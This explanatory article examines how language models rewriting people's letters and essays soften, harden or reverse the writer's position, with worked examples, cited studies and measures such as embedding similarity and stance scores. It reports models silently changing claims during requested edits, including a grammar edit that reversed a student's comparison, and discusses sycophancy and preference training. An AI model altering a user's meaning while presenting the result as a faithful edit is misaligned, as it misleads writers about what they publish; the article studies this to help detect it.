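# Sycophancy and stance-flattening: how language models change a writer's position when they rewrite

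## What happens when a language model rewrites an opinion

People now often ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to improve their emails, essays, letters and reports. When the text expresses an opinion, the rewrite may state it less firmly, state it more firmly, or shift it toward the opposing view. Writers can easily miss this because the prose, which is what they asked about, has improved. Researchers have begun to measure how often these shifts happen and in which direction.

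Suppose a reader of a local newspaper drafts this letter:

> The council should close Mill Street to cars this year. Since January, drivers have hit three people on the crossing that children use outside the school. The shopkeepers say they will lose trade, but they said the same about the bus lane and were wrong.

The reader asks a chatbot to improve it and gets this:

> Since January, several concerning collisions near the school have highlighted the need for a thoughtful conversation about safety on Mill Street. While local businesses have raised understandable concerns about trade, experience with the bus lane suggests that these impacts may be manageable. The council should consider whether restricting traffic at certain times could create a safer environment for everyone.

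The new letter is smoother and more courteous, and a newspaper might well prefer it. But a council could satisfy its request by holding one meeting and deciding to do nothing. The rewrite replaces "close" with "consider whether restricting" and drops the deadline. It describes three people hit by cars as "several concerning collisions". The flat statement that the shopkeepers were wrong last time is now a suggestion that some impacts may be manageable. The writer may have wanted a gentler tone toward the shopkeepers, but is much less likely to have wanted to drop the request to close the street, though it takes some care to tell a change of wording from a change of claim.

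### How an assistant model comes to edit text

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. An assistant model is a language model that its developer has trained further to respond usefully to requests.

When asked to improve a letter, a chatbot normally generates a whole new one, piece by piece, using the original as input. A sentence from the original remains only if the model reproduces it. A spellchecker, by contrast, marks individual words and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

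Training has roughly three steps. The developer first has the model predict enormous quantities of text from web pages, books and code. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. A model at this stage can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to help. Given the Mill Street letter, it might continue with a second letter from an angry shopkeeper.

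Next, the developer collects requests paired with good responses, some written by people and some by other models, and trains the model to predict those responses. If the collection includes requests to improve a paragraph, the model learns from the sample answers what an improved paragraph looks like.

The last step is preference training, which pushes the model toward outputs that people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. A common version assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

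P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model predicts that raters will choose either answer half the time if the scores are equal, and will choose answer A about 88% of the time if it leads by two points. Once these predictions are reasonably accurate, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher.

Training methods vary. A model working from written principles may compare answers in place of people, and much recent training rewards answers that a program can check, such as code that runs. There is no equally simple check on whether an edited letter keeps its writer's meaning. For a rater comparing two versions of a stranger's letter, it is much harder to judge which one still says what the stranger believes than which one reads better. Whether this difficulty explains any of the shifts that researchers have measured is a separate question.

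### What people ask for when they write

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and writing is one of its three leading uses, along with practical guidance and information-seeking, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Writing makes up 28.1% of all use and about 40% of use for work in OpenAI's global usage data, which Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) used as a benchmark in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*.

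According to United Nations University's summary of OpenAI's 2025 usage study, 24% of messages are requests for writing. Two-thirds of those requests, or about one message in six, ask the model to edit, critique or translate text that the user supplied.

Office workers ask chatbots for edits even more often. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts to Microsoft's workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot Chat, from one week in February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. The wider category of refining existing content made up 38% of prompts from people in real estate and property management, and 17% from people in software and IT. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp reports for the polling company Gallup that 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Of those users, 51% used it for writing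 and editing, which is about one American worker in four.

People very often ask models to rewrite their text, but it is less clear whether the share of such requests is growing. Creating written and visual materials is still the most common work use on ChatGPT's consumer plans, but its share is shrinking as more specialised tasks grow, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). On Microsoft's chatbot, Counts and colleagues saw content refinement rise from under 22% of prompts to 28.5% over the summer of 2025. None of these figures separates a letter about a road closure from a shipping notice, so they don't show how often the text contains an opinion someone could dispute.

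Rewriting requests differ in how much they leave the model to decide. A writer who asks for corrected grammar wants only the errors changed. One who asks for polish has settled the claim but left the wording open. If the writer asks for expansion, the model has to supply reasons or examples that the writer never gave. A request for a draft from a line or two of notes leaves nearly everything to the model, sometimes including the conclusion. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, saw most of this range when they gave people a chatbot to use as they liked while writing an essay. Some participants asked for ideas, some had the model build on text they had written, some wrote an opening paragraph and asked for the rest, and some asked for the whole essay. Twelve of the 55 would not let it write any of their essay.

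Proofreading alone is probably a small share of what writers ask language models to do, and it may be the rarest kind of request. In the story-writing experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 38% of requests were for edits such as condensing or restructuring, 30% were for a full story, and only 3% were for help with spelling or grammar. These participants were writing stories, though, and someone with a finished op-ed might ask for different help.

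The instructions also tend to be short. One of the student requests collected in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) begins "reword to make more sense", which leaves the model to infer what the student meant. Sometimes the user wants a gentler tone but the same content. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California, who scribbles notes to parents without worrying about how they sound, tells a chatbot what tone she wants, and has it try again if the result isn't quite right. She now gets fewer complaints. Because some writers want their text softened, judging whether a gentler rewrite is a fault requires knowing what the writer asked for.

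Hatzidakis rereads what comes back. How much writers reread depends partly on the product. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article in its chat products had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, its tool for longer and more independent tasks, the median session that produced one had one human prompt. Thirteen rounds give a writer several chances to notice that a claim has changed.

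### Terms for what can change

A text's position, or stance, is what it asserts on a disputed question, including which side it takes and how firmly. The Mill Street draft's position is that the council should close the street to cars this year, without conditions.

Stance-flattening is a rewrite that moves a position toward the middle. It can weaken the claim, qualify it, or present the opposing view alongside it. The chatbot's version of the letter does all three. It changes closing to restricting, applies the restriction only "at certain times", and presents the shopkeepers' worry, which the writer had raised in order to rebut, as an understandable concern.

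A directional shift moves texts toward the same side of a question, whichever side they began on. A shopkeeper might also write to the paper, saying that Mill Street must stay open, and ask the same chatbot for help. If the shopkeeper's letter comes back weaker and the letter from the reader who wants the street closed comes back stronger, the model has shifted both toward closure. If both come back weaker, it has flattened them. Neither the shopkeeper, who sees only one letter, nor a researcher who collects drafts from only one side can tell which happened.

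Writers may not feel they have lost anything when a rewrite shifts their position in one direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical social media user who drafts the remark that "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students". The user clicks a button marked "Improve my post", gets back a call to "embrace the potential of AI" and revolutionise education, finds it more engaging, and publishes it. The user already favoured AI in education, but the published post is much more strongly in favour than the draft. LinkedIn offered a feature for improving posts for more than two years before discontinuing it.

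Writers express much of their stance through small words. A hedge lowers the commitment a sentence expresses, as "may" does in "closing the street may prevent collisions". A booster raises it, as "clearly" does in "closing the street will clearly prevent collisions". Together with the choice of verb, hedges and boosters set a text's expressed certainty, which is how sure the text sounds about its claims, whether or not they are true. Both examples make the same prediction, and its accuracy depends only on what happens to traffic after Mill Street closes.

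Some hedges carry information. If an engineer says a street closure "may" prevent collisions, and uses "may" because the only available study was small, an editor who deletes the word to make the prose crisper changes the finding. A writer can also be unsure of the facts but firm about what to do, as in "We can't be sure this will prevent the next accident. Close the street anyway." A rewrite could damage either the uncertainty or the firmness while leaving the other intact.

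### An agreeable assistant that waters down its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with, praising or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy or sound judgment. A chatbot is sycophantic when it calls a poor business plan brilliant, or abandons a correct answer because the user objects.

The Mill Street rewrite is odd by comparison. If the writer had made their view plain and asked the same chatbot whether the council should close the street, a sycophantic model would have tended to take their side. When asked to polish the letter, it returned a text that supports the writer's view less strongly than the writer does. It might even have praised the draft first. Perhaps pleasing a person in conversation and producing prose that a rater likes are separate habits that conflict here, and research on sycophancy is relevant to that question.

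The evidence that models generally flatten opinions is mixed. Researchers have reported at least four kinds of change. Abdulhai and colleagues describe essays that move toward neutral, while Tsirtsis and colleagues describe posts that move toward one side. Other researchers report that cautious statements become more certain and that writing loses emotion, although the findings on emotion conflict.

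In the strict sense, flattening means only movement toward neutral. A rewrite that changes "may" to "will" does nearly the opposite, and one that removes the anger may leave the claim just as strong. "Models soften what you write" is therefore a fairly specific hypothesis. If it is right, firm claims should come back weaker whichever side they take, and tentative claims should not come back stronger. A single edit can also soften the tone while strengthening the claim. For example, changing "this damn scheme might actually cut collisions" to "this scheme will significantly reduce collisions" removes both the writer's temper and the writer's doubt.

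## Telling a change of wording from a change of claim

An editor can replace nearly every word of a sentence without changing its claim, or reverse the claim by swapping two nouns. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to whether a rewrite has kept the writer's position. Comparing the two versions of the claim part by part works better.

### Seven parts of a claim

Each row below changes one part of a claim in an argument about phones at a school.

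| Part of the claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Side taken | The school should ban phones. | The school should teach pupils to manage their phones. |
| Expressed certainty | A ban will improve concentration. | A ban could improve concentration. |
| Scope | Most teachers want a ban. | Some teachers want a ban. |
| Conditions | The school should ban phones this term. | The school should ban phones this term unless parents object. |
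| Weight given to the other side | Parents worry about emergencies, but the office has a telephone. | The office has a telephone, but parents worry about emergencies. |
| Who holds the view | Phones are ruining lessons. | Some teachers feel that phones are ruining lessons. |
| Attitude | Shamefully, the school waited until after the exams. | The school waited until after the exams. |

The new sentence in the first row doesn't contradict the old one, but it drops the ban, so a parent who opposes a ban could agree with it. In the row about parents and the telephone, both versions contain the same two facts, but most readers will assume that the first writer thinks the worry has an answer and that the second thinks it doesn't. In the row about ruined lessons, a complaint about phones has become a report about teachers. The new sentence would be true even if only two teachers felt that way and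 lessons were going well.

Linguists have studied many of the words involved. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, examined 240 research articles from eight disciplines and sorted the ways writers position themselves into hedges, boosters, attitude markers and self-mention. Attitude markers, such as "unfortunately" and "remarkable", show how the writer feels about something rather than how sure the writer is. Self-mention is mostly "I", "we" and "my".

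Hedges appeared 14.5 times per thousand words in these articles, two and a half times as often as boosters. Philosophers hedged more than twice as often as mechanical engineers. An editor therefore can't tell from the number of hedges alone whether a writer is being timid. The researchers Hyland interviewed also disagreed about how firm to be. A sociologist complained that nobody knows the work of people who stay in the middle and use words like "suggest", while a biologist warned that people who commit firmly to a position may not get published.

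The term "hedge" originally covered more than softening words. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, applied it to words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy", and his list includes "very" and "strictly speaking" as well as "sort of". He was interested in categories with unclear boundaries. He argued that people treat a robin as more of a bird than a penguin is, so "sort of a bird" sounds odd for a robin but natural for a penguin.

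Some hedges, such as Lakoff's "sort of", express degree, while others, such as "perhaps", express doubt. An editor who changes "the rule is perhaps unfair" to "the rule is somewhat unfair" may think both words are just polite, but the edit replaces the writer's doubt about whether the rule is unfair with a claim about how unfair it is. Replacing a phrase with one that a thesaurus might well list as a synonym can also change the claim. Lakoff judged it true that Richard Nixon was "technically" a Quaker and false that he was one "strictly speaking", because Nixon met the formal definition but lacked the religious and ethical views typical of Quakers.

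Readers also differ over how much certainty a hedge conveys, so Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat a statement's certainty as a spread of probabilities across readers instead of a single value. They judge the whole statement because cues in the same sentence can affect each other. "I suspect the scheme has probably failed" sounds less sure than "The scheme has probably failed", though both contain "probably". An edit can therefore change how certain a claim sounds even if it keeps every "may" and "probably".

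### What a sentence entails, presupposes and suggests

Suppose a nurse drafts this comment for a council consultation:

> The council should scrap the parking levy. It punishes night-shift nurses and has raised almost nothing.

Readers will infer more from these two sentences than the words state, and a rewrite can change any of those inferences. Philosophers and linguists distinguish three kinds.

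One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "the levy has raised almost nothing" entails "the levy has not raised a large sum", so anyone who accepts the first and denies the second contradicts themselves.

A presupposition is something the writer takes for granted. By writing "the parking levy", the nurse assumes that there is one. Many ordinary expressions carry presuppositions, including "stop", "know" and phrases beginning with "the" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Presupposition*, 2011). The usual test is to turn the sentence into a denial or a question and see whether the assumption remains. If the nurse asks "Should the council scrap the parking levy?", the nurse is no longer committed to scrapping it but still assumes that it exists.

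A rewrite can make a claim harder to dispute by presupposing it. Suppose the nurse had written "The levy has failed" and got back "The council does not realise that the levy has failed." The new sentence takes the failure for granted, as would "The council realises that the levy has failed." A councillor who thinks the levy is a success has to interrupt to say so. *Presuppositions versus entailments* describes a test for presupposition, which is whether "Hey, wait a minute!" sounds like a natural reply. If you are not good at Go, it sounds natural after "You love that you're good at Go" but odd after "You demonstrated that you're good at Go", where "No, I didn't" fits better. The test sometimes gives strange results, so it is best used alongside the others.

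The third kind of inference is an implicature, the term Grice (1975) used in *Logic and conversation* for what speakers imply or suggest without saying it. "The levy has hurt some nurses" suggests that it hasn't hurt all of them. This limit is only suggested, because the nurse could add "in fact, it has hurt every one of them" without contradicting herself. She would contradict herself if she added "in fact, it has raised millions" to her draft.

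A single connecting word can imply a claim. In one of Grice's examples, "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", the word "therefore" implies that bravery follows from being English. Editors often add words like this to make prose flow. If the nurse writes "The levy began in March. Forty nurses have left since", an editor who joins the sentences with "therefore" makes her imply that the nurses left because of the levy.

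### Three tests for a rewrite

The simplest test uses entailment. One version entails the other if nobody could accept the first and reject the second without contradicting themselves. If each version entails the other, they make the same claim. If only the draft entails the rewrite, the rewrite is weaker, as when an editor changes "Most nurses pay the levy" to "Some nurses pay the levy". If only the rewrite entails the draft, the rewrite is stronger. If neither entails the other, the model has produced a different claim.

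This test misses changes of emphasis. The two sentences about worried parents and the office telephone pass it because they state the same facts. It also misses changes of attitude, unless the emotional word adds something that could be true or false.

Another way to compare two versions is to think of the best objection to the draft and check whether it also applies to the rewrite. If the accounts showed that the parking levy had raised £2 million, the nurse's second reason, that the levy has raised almost nothing, would be wrong. "Critics say the levy has raised almost nothing" could still be true, because it only reports what critics say. When an objection refutes the draft but not the rewrite, the rewrite usually claims less. If an objection works only against the rewrite, the model has added a claim the writer never made.

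The last test is whether the writer would defend the new sentence in public. It draws on the idea that asserting something is a kind of commitment. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that a person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth, and some later accounts add a duty to defend it when someone objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, people use assertions to coordinate their actions and defend arguments as well as to share information. Other people may act on the nurse's comment, and they will hold her responsible for its wording.

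One test is to imagine a councillor reading the rewritten comment aloud at a meeting and asking the nurse to justify it. If she would honestly reply "I didn't mean that", the claim has changed. This test catches changes in emphasis and attitude that an entailment check can miss. But it can fail when a writer is willing to defend a claim she hadn't thought of before she saw the rewrite. She may prefer the new claim, and a more careful claim can be an improvement, but she should make the change knowingly.

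### One comment, four rewrites

Here are four ways a model might rewrite the nurse's comment. This rewrite changes only the wording:

> The council ought to abolish the parking levy. It punishes nurses who work nights, and it has brought in next to nothing.

This one is softer:

> The council may wish to review the parking levy. It can be difficult for some nurses who work nights, and it has raised less than many people hoped.

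This is a summary-style rewrite, which reports what people can say about a question where the draft argued for an answer:

> The parking levy has prompted debate about how the council should manage traffic and raise money. Critics say that it burdens night-shift nurses and has raised little, while supporters argue that it discourages unnecessary journeys. The council will need to weigh these concerns carefully.

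And this one is harder:

> The council must scrap the disgraceful parking levy immediately. It punishes every nurse who works nights and has obviously raised nothing at all.

The table marks what each version does to the seven parts of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Wording only | Softened | Summary-style | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side taken | Unchanged | "Should scrap" becomes "may wish to review" | No side | Same side, but "should" becomes "must" |
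| Expressed certainty | Unchanged | "Punishes" becomes "can be difficult" | Certain only about what other people say | "Obviously" added |
| Scope | Unchanged | "Some" nurses; "less than many people hoped" | "Little" replaces "almost nothing" | "Every" nurse; "nothing at all" |
| Conditions | Unchanged | Unchanged | The council must weigh concerns first | "Immediately" added |
| Weight given to the other side | Unchanged | Unchanged | Supporters get an argument of their own | Unchanged |
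| Who holds the view | Unchanged | Unchanged | Critics, in place of the nurse | Unchanged |
| Attitude | Unchanged | "Punishes" gone | "Punishes" becomes "burdens" | "Disgraceful" added |

The first rewrite changes about half the words and would satisfy the nurse on all three tests. It keeps "punishes" because the obvious replacements, such as "affects", are weaker. A levy can affect nurses without harming them.

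The softened version still leans against the levy, but a councillor who wants to keep the levy could vote for the review. The remark about money is now almost impossible to refute, because it would be true even of a levy that raised £2 million when people had hoped for £3 million.

The hardened version is easier to refute, though it might look like a more forceful form of the same argument. One nurse who cycles to work disproves "every nurse", and £50 in the accounts disproves "nothing at all". Neither fact contradicts the draft. If the nurse sent the hardened version, she could have to defend two exaggerations that she never wrote.

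The nurse's comment and the summary-style version don't entail each other. Someone could agree with the nurse without believing that anyone supports the levy, or accept the whole summary and still think the levy should stay. The summary also introduces the point about unnecessary journeys. That point might be true, but the nurse didn't make it, and it adds an argument for the levy to her comment when she wants the levy abolished.

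### How an argument turns into a summary

A model may produce a summary-style rewrite in a single pass, but it is easier to see what has happened if the changes come one at a time. Suppose the nurse had begun with a more personal version:

> I work nights at the hospital, and I think the council should scrap the parking levy. It punishes night-shift nurses and has raised almost nothing.

1. The thesis turns into a topic: "I work nights at the hospital, and I think the future of the parking levy deserves attention. It punishes night-shift nurses and has raised almost nothing."
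2. The word "I" disappears: "The future of the parking levy deserves attention. It punishes night-shift nurses and has raised almost nothing."
3. Critics appear: "The future of the parking levy deserves attention. Critics say that it punishes night-shift nurses and has raised almost nothing."
4. The ending balances: "The future of the parking levy deserves attention. Critics say that it punishes night-shift nurses and has raised almost nothing. Supporters say that it reduces traffic. Both views merit consideration."

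An editor could defend each step. The new opening is more courteous, many teachers tell students to avoid "I", attributing a claim looks careful, and mentioning the other side seems fair. The first step is the most harmful because it removes the request. After the second, the comment is still a complaint about the levy, but the reader no longer knows that a nurse wrote it. After the third, nobody in the text is complaining on their own behalf.

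Removing "I" matters more in some genres than in others. One philosopher Hyland interviewed valued the word because it shows colleagues where the writer stands and that the writer believes the argument. A biologist thought a paper was stronger without "we did this" and "we think that", since readers already know that researchers were involved. Removing "we" from a laboratory report may change only the wording. But in the nurse's comment, "I work nights at the hospital" was also evidence, so removing it would weaken the support for the nurse's claim.

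Each of these steps has a counterpart in the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise. When asked for a general revision, all three models cut pronouns of every kind by 40 to 60%. When asked to expand a student's light-hearted paragraph about Google's self-driving cars, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the reference to *Back to the Future* and added that the spread of the cars "presents a complex dual potential". Another student had concluded that the cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5-mini's light edit opens the final paragraph with "serious trade-offs" and "real benefits for certain groups", though it still recommends improving ordinary cars first.

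The same model also did roughly the reverse. One student described what "those for self-driving cars" and "those against" them argue, listed four objections, granted that both sides had valid points, and concluded in favour. GPT-5-mini's general revision removed both attributions, reduced the objections to a concession that the technology is imperfect and needs careful development and regulation, and opened by saying that "a careful assessment" shows the benefits outweigh the risks. It kept the student's conclusion and made it firmer, but cut most of the opponents' case.

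### A grammar edit that reversed a comparison

Abdulhai and colleagues asked a Claude Haiku model to revise a student's essay on self-driving cars for grammar. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and so "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. In the model's version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and America is not ready for the cars "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

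The reversed comparison is the most serious change. The student claimed that the benefits don't outweigh the drawbacks, but in the edit, the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. Both claims can be true only if the benefits and drawbacks are exactly equal. The new reason also works against the conclusion it is meant to support, because if the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, it is hard to see why America should wait.

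Removing "perhaps" makes the conclusion firmer, while the added condition limits it. The student didn't say what would make the country ready, but in the edited version, that depends on efficient implementation. Someone who thinks the cars are unsafe could agree with the student and reject the edited version, because an efficient rollout of unsafe cars wouldn't help. The edit also changes an earlier sentence, where the student expected the transition to cause "lingering tension", by adding that the transition will last until production costs fall. The student's passage doesn't mention those costs.

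Both versions conclude that America is not ready, but the edit strengthened that conclusion in one place, qualified it in another, and undermined the reason for it. Neither "softened" nor "hardened" describes the edit well, and a reader who checked only which side each version ends on would miss these changes.

The model also received written feedback on the essay from a human expert, which in this collection could cover claims, evidence and reasoning as well as surface errors. The production costs and the added condition may have been attempts to follow that feedback. The reversal is harder to explain this way, because an expert is unlikely to have asked for a reason that contradicts the conclusion. In general, grammar edits made with feedback moved the essays about three times as far as those made without it, for both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by one of the researchers' numerical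 measures. The example therefore shows that a model can change a claim when asked to edit grammar, but it isn't representative of what happens when someone asks only for proofreading.

Another grammar edit in the study softened the writer's claims in a more familiar way. The student who called the cars a hindrance had written that trials in several places were "proving" that the cars created more danger than the convenience was worth. After GPT-5-mini's edit, the trials only "suggest" that this "may" be so. The student had also concluded that the cars will be a hindrance, and the edit changed this to say they are "likely" to be one "in the near term". Yet the model also stated flatly in the opening paragraph that the risks and costs outweigh the benefits. The edit would therefore seem to strengthen the student's position if only the opening were quoted, and to weaken it if only the ending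 were.

### Tone, irony and unclear drafts

Tone is sometimes part of the claim. Lakoff's best example is "Esther Williams is a regular fish", said of a swimmer and film star. The sentence is true because she swam well and was at home in water. Its truth depends entirely on what people associate with fish, since "regular" presupposes that she wasn't one. Lakoff concluded that a word's associations can't always be separated from its effect on whether a sentence is true.

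"Punishes" works a little like this in the nurse's comment. The word is figurative and conveys that nurses suffer for something they can't reasonably avoid, such as driving to work when the buses have stopped. If an editor replaces it with "charges", the sentence becomes true of any levy that nurses pay, fair or unfair, and no longer makes a complaint. If the nurse had written "this wretched levy", an editor could delete "wretched" and remove only her anger. An editor can check for this difference by replacing the emotional word with a neutral one and seeing whether the writer still has a grievance.

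Any test applied to the literal words fails on irony. Suppose the nurse writes "Congratulations to the council on a levy that has nearly paid for its own signs," and a model returns "The council deserves recognition for a levy that has nearly covered the cost of its signs." Read literally, the two versions say much the same thing, but the nurse was mocking the council and now appears to be praising it. The remedy is to write down what she meant in plain words, perhaps "The levy has raised hardly any money", and compare the rewrite with that.

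A rewrite can also remove a joke while keeping its point. The student who was sceptical about self-driving cars opened by saying that not having to pay attention while driving is "cool", but dying because the car made a mistake is not. In GPT-5-mini's general revision, the risk of dying "is not worth it". This keeps the student's position, and a newspaper editor might have made the same change, but would probably have asked first. The grammar edit kept more of the joke, but changed the convenience to something that only "sounds appealing". The student had conceded that the pleasure was real, whereas "sounds" suggests that it may not be.

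Drafts are hardest to judge when the writer hasn't settled on a claim. One student weighed points for and against self-driving cars and ended up "wary" of them and unwilling to buy one, but never made clear whether other people should have them. After reading the expert's feedback, the student decided that "we should not popularize self-driven cars" and added arguments about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. GPT-5-mini's general revision instead supported "continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", though the writer still declined to buy a car.

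Both conclusions fit the draft. Someone who wouldn't buy a self-driving car might want to keep them off the roads, or might want engineers to keep improving them. The model didn't contradict anything the student had written, so comparing its version with the draft alone would not have exposed the problem. The student's own revision exposes it by showing which conclusion the student chose. When instructed to keep to a similar length, GPT-5-mini left the question open, as the draft had. An editor who wanted a clearer essay would have had to ask the student whether other people should be driving these cars.

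## Measuring how far a rewrite has moved

Comparing a draft with its rewrite part by part takes a careful reader several minutes, so researchers who study thousands of rewrites reduce each text, or each pair of texts, to a number. The simplest measures detect only that the words have changed. Others detect changes in content, in the side taken or in certainty, but none covers all seven parts of a claim.

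### Counting words

The simplest comparison ignores word order. Counting how often each word appears in a text and dividing by the text's length gives a probability distribution over words. Call the draft's distribution P and the rewrite's Q, and let M be their average, so that M(w) = (P(w) + Q(w)) / 2 for each word w. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far P and Q lie from that average:

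JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w) / M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w) / M(w))

Each sum runs over all the words, and a word missing from a text adds nothing to that text's sum. The divergence is 0 if the two texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. "The council should close Mill Street" and "The council may close Mill Street" differ in one word out of six, so their divergence is 1/6, or about 0.17.

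Abdulhai and colleagues used this measure to compare students' drafts with later versions by the students and by models. It shows how much of a writer's vocabulary survives, which matters to people who want to sound like themselves, but like any count of changed words, it doesn't measure whether the meaning changed. "The benefits outweigh the drawbacks" and "The drawbacks outweigh the benefits" have a divergence of 0 because they contain the same words, even though they take opposite positions. "Phones ruin lessons" and "Mobiles wreck classes" have a divergence of 1 because they share no words, though a teacher could use either to make the same complaint.

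A researcher can count only the words that express stance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives two short lists of such words. The hedges include "might", "may", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", and the boosters include "clearly", "obviously" and "undoubtedly". A program searches for whole words, so it doesn't count the "may" in "maybe". It also ignores a match if a negative word such as "not" or "never" is among the three words before it.

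These counts have a direction, which the Jensen-Shannon divergence lacks, because hedges can become more or less common. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), which examines rewrites of personal stories, reports changes in stance markers as Cohen's d. This is the average change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much texts typically vary:

d = (mean in rewrites − mean in drafts) / standard deviation

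A positive d means that the feature is more common in the rewrites.

Word lists miss any doubt that a writer expresses in other ways. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from earlier research: "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship." The sentence is uncertain but contains no hedge words. The list would find only "may" in the softened version of the nurse's comment about the parking levy, and nothing in the summary-style version, which takes no side.

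### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that represents a text. An embedding model produces these lists so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for the lists' lengths as vectors. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Embeddings can give synonyms similar values, so the two complaints about phones would probably have a high similarity.

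Cosine similarity works fairly well for texts that differ a lot. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) took 200 pairs of passages from discussions, ranging from very close to very distant, and had two language models rate how similar each pair was in meaning. Pairs whose embeddings were farther apart tended to get lower ratings, with rank correlations of −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

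But embeddings are much less reliable when two texts are about the same thing, as a draft and its rewrite nearly always are. Truong and colleagues used a strong embedding model called MPNet to measure how close several sentences were to "Global warming is real". The contradiction "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than the emphatic agreement "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which scored 0.78.

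Truong and colleagues trace the problem to how embedding models learn. The models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites often appear in similar contexts. A small word also has little effect on the embedding of a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants for former Fulbright scholars. Versions saying that money "may be available" and "may very well be available" have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

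Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested this on a larger scale, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Cao added a simple negation of the first sentence in each pair and checked whether the first sentence's embedding was closer to the negation or to the second sentence. The negation was closer 52% of the time for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and about 23% of the time for near-paraphrases, rated above 0.8. For one near-paraphrase, a pair of headlines about polar bears and obesity, eight of nine embedding models placed the first headline closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie.

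Checks on rewrites are especially prone to this error because reversing a sentence usually changes fewer words than paraphrasing it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured word overlap by dividing the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A typical reversal had an overlap of 0.72 with the original, compared with 0.06 for a faithful full rewrite. If an embedding is highly sensitive to wording, it will score the reversal as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite.

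Frias also audited a check that a working system used to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It caught none of 56 such changes. One rewrite changed an instruction from withholding a study drug from patients with chest tightness to administering it, yet the similarity was 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" was among the changes the check handled worst, which is a serious drawback for measuring flattening this way.

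These test sets were small, with ten pairs in each condition of the main experiment. Embeddings do contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that changed about the same share of the words, the best two of nine model set-ups placed the reversal further from the original 79 to 90% of the time. But a chatbot asked to improve a letter may change any number of words.

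Negation may be easier to detect than other changes of meaning. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models on a sentence in another language and two English versions, one correct and one with a single change of meaning. The models most reliably placed the correct version closer to the original when the change was a negation. They did worse when the change swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or replaced it with a more general one, such as "bird" for "penguin". Accuracy was also about 15% lower on paragraphs with one changed sentence than on single sentences. If a rewrite weakens only the thesis of an essay, the similarity between the two whole essays will probably stay high.

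Embeddings can still show whether many rewrites move the same way. Abdulhai and colleagues found the two directions in which the essays' embeddings varied most, plotted each essay along them, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. If arrows from very different essays point the same way, the model is probably making the same kind of change to each. But the arrows don't show what that change is. It could be more support for self-driving cars, more formal prose, or both.

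### Scoring the side a text takes

A stance score runs from 0 for a text against something to 1 for a text in favour of it. Tsirtsis and colleagues compute theirs from embeddings too, but they compare each text with two reference points instead of comparing it with its own draft. For feminism, for example, they average the embeddings of posts that people had labelled as in favour, which gives a reference point F. The average of the posts against it gives a second point, A. A text with embedding t then scores

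s = 1 / (1 + e^−((cos(t, F) − cos(t, A)) / T))

T controls how sharply the score responds to differences in similarity. A text equally similar to F and A scores 0.5. If T is 0.1, a text whose similarity to F is 0.1 higher than its similarity to A scores 0.73.

The researchers repeat this with five embedding models and average the five scores, giving more weight to the models that were more accurate on 40 labelled texts per topic. They also instruct the models to focus on whether a text supports or opposes the topic. The combined score put 87% of the human-written posts on the correct side, with accuracy ranging from 82% for feminism to 92% for climate change.

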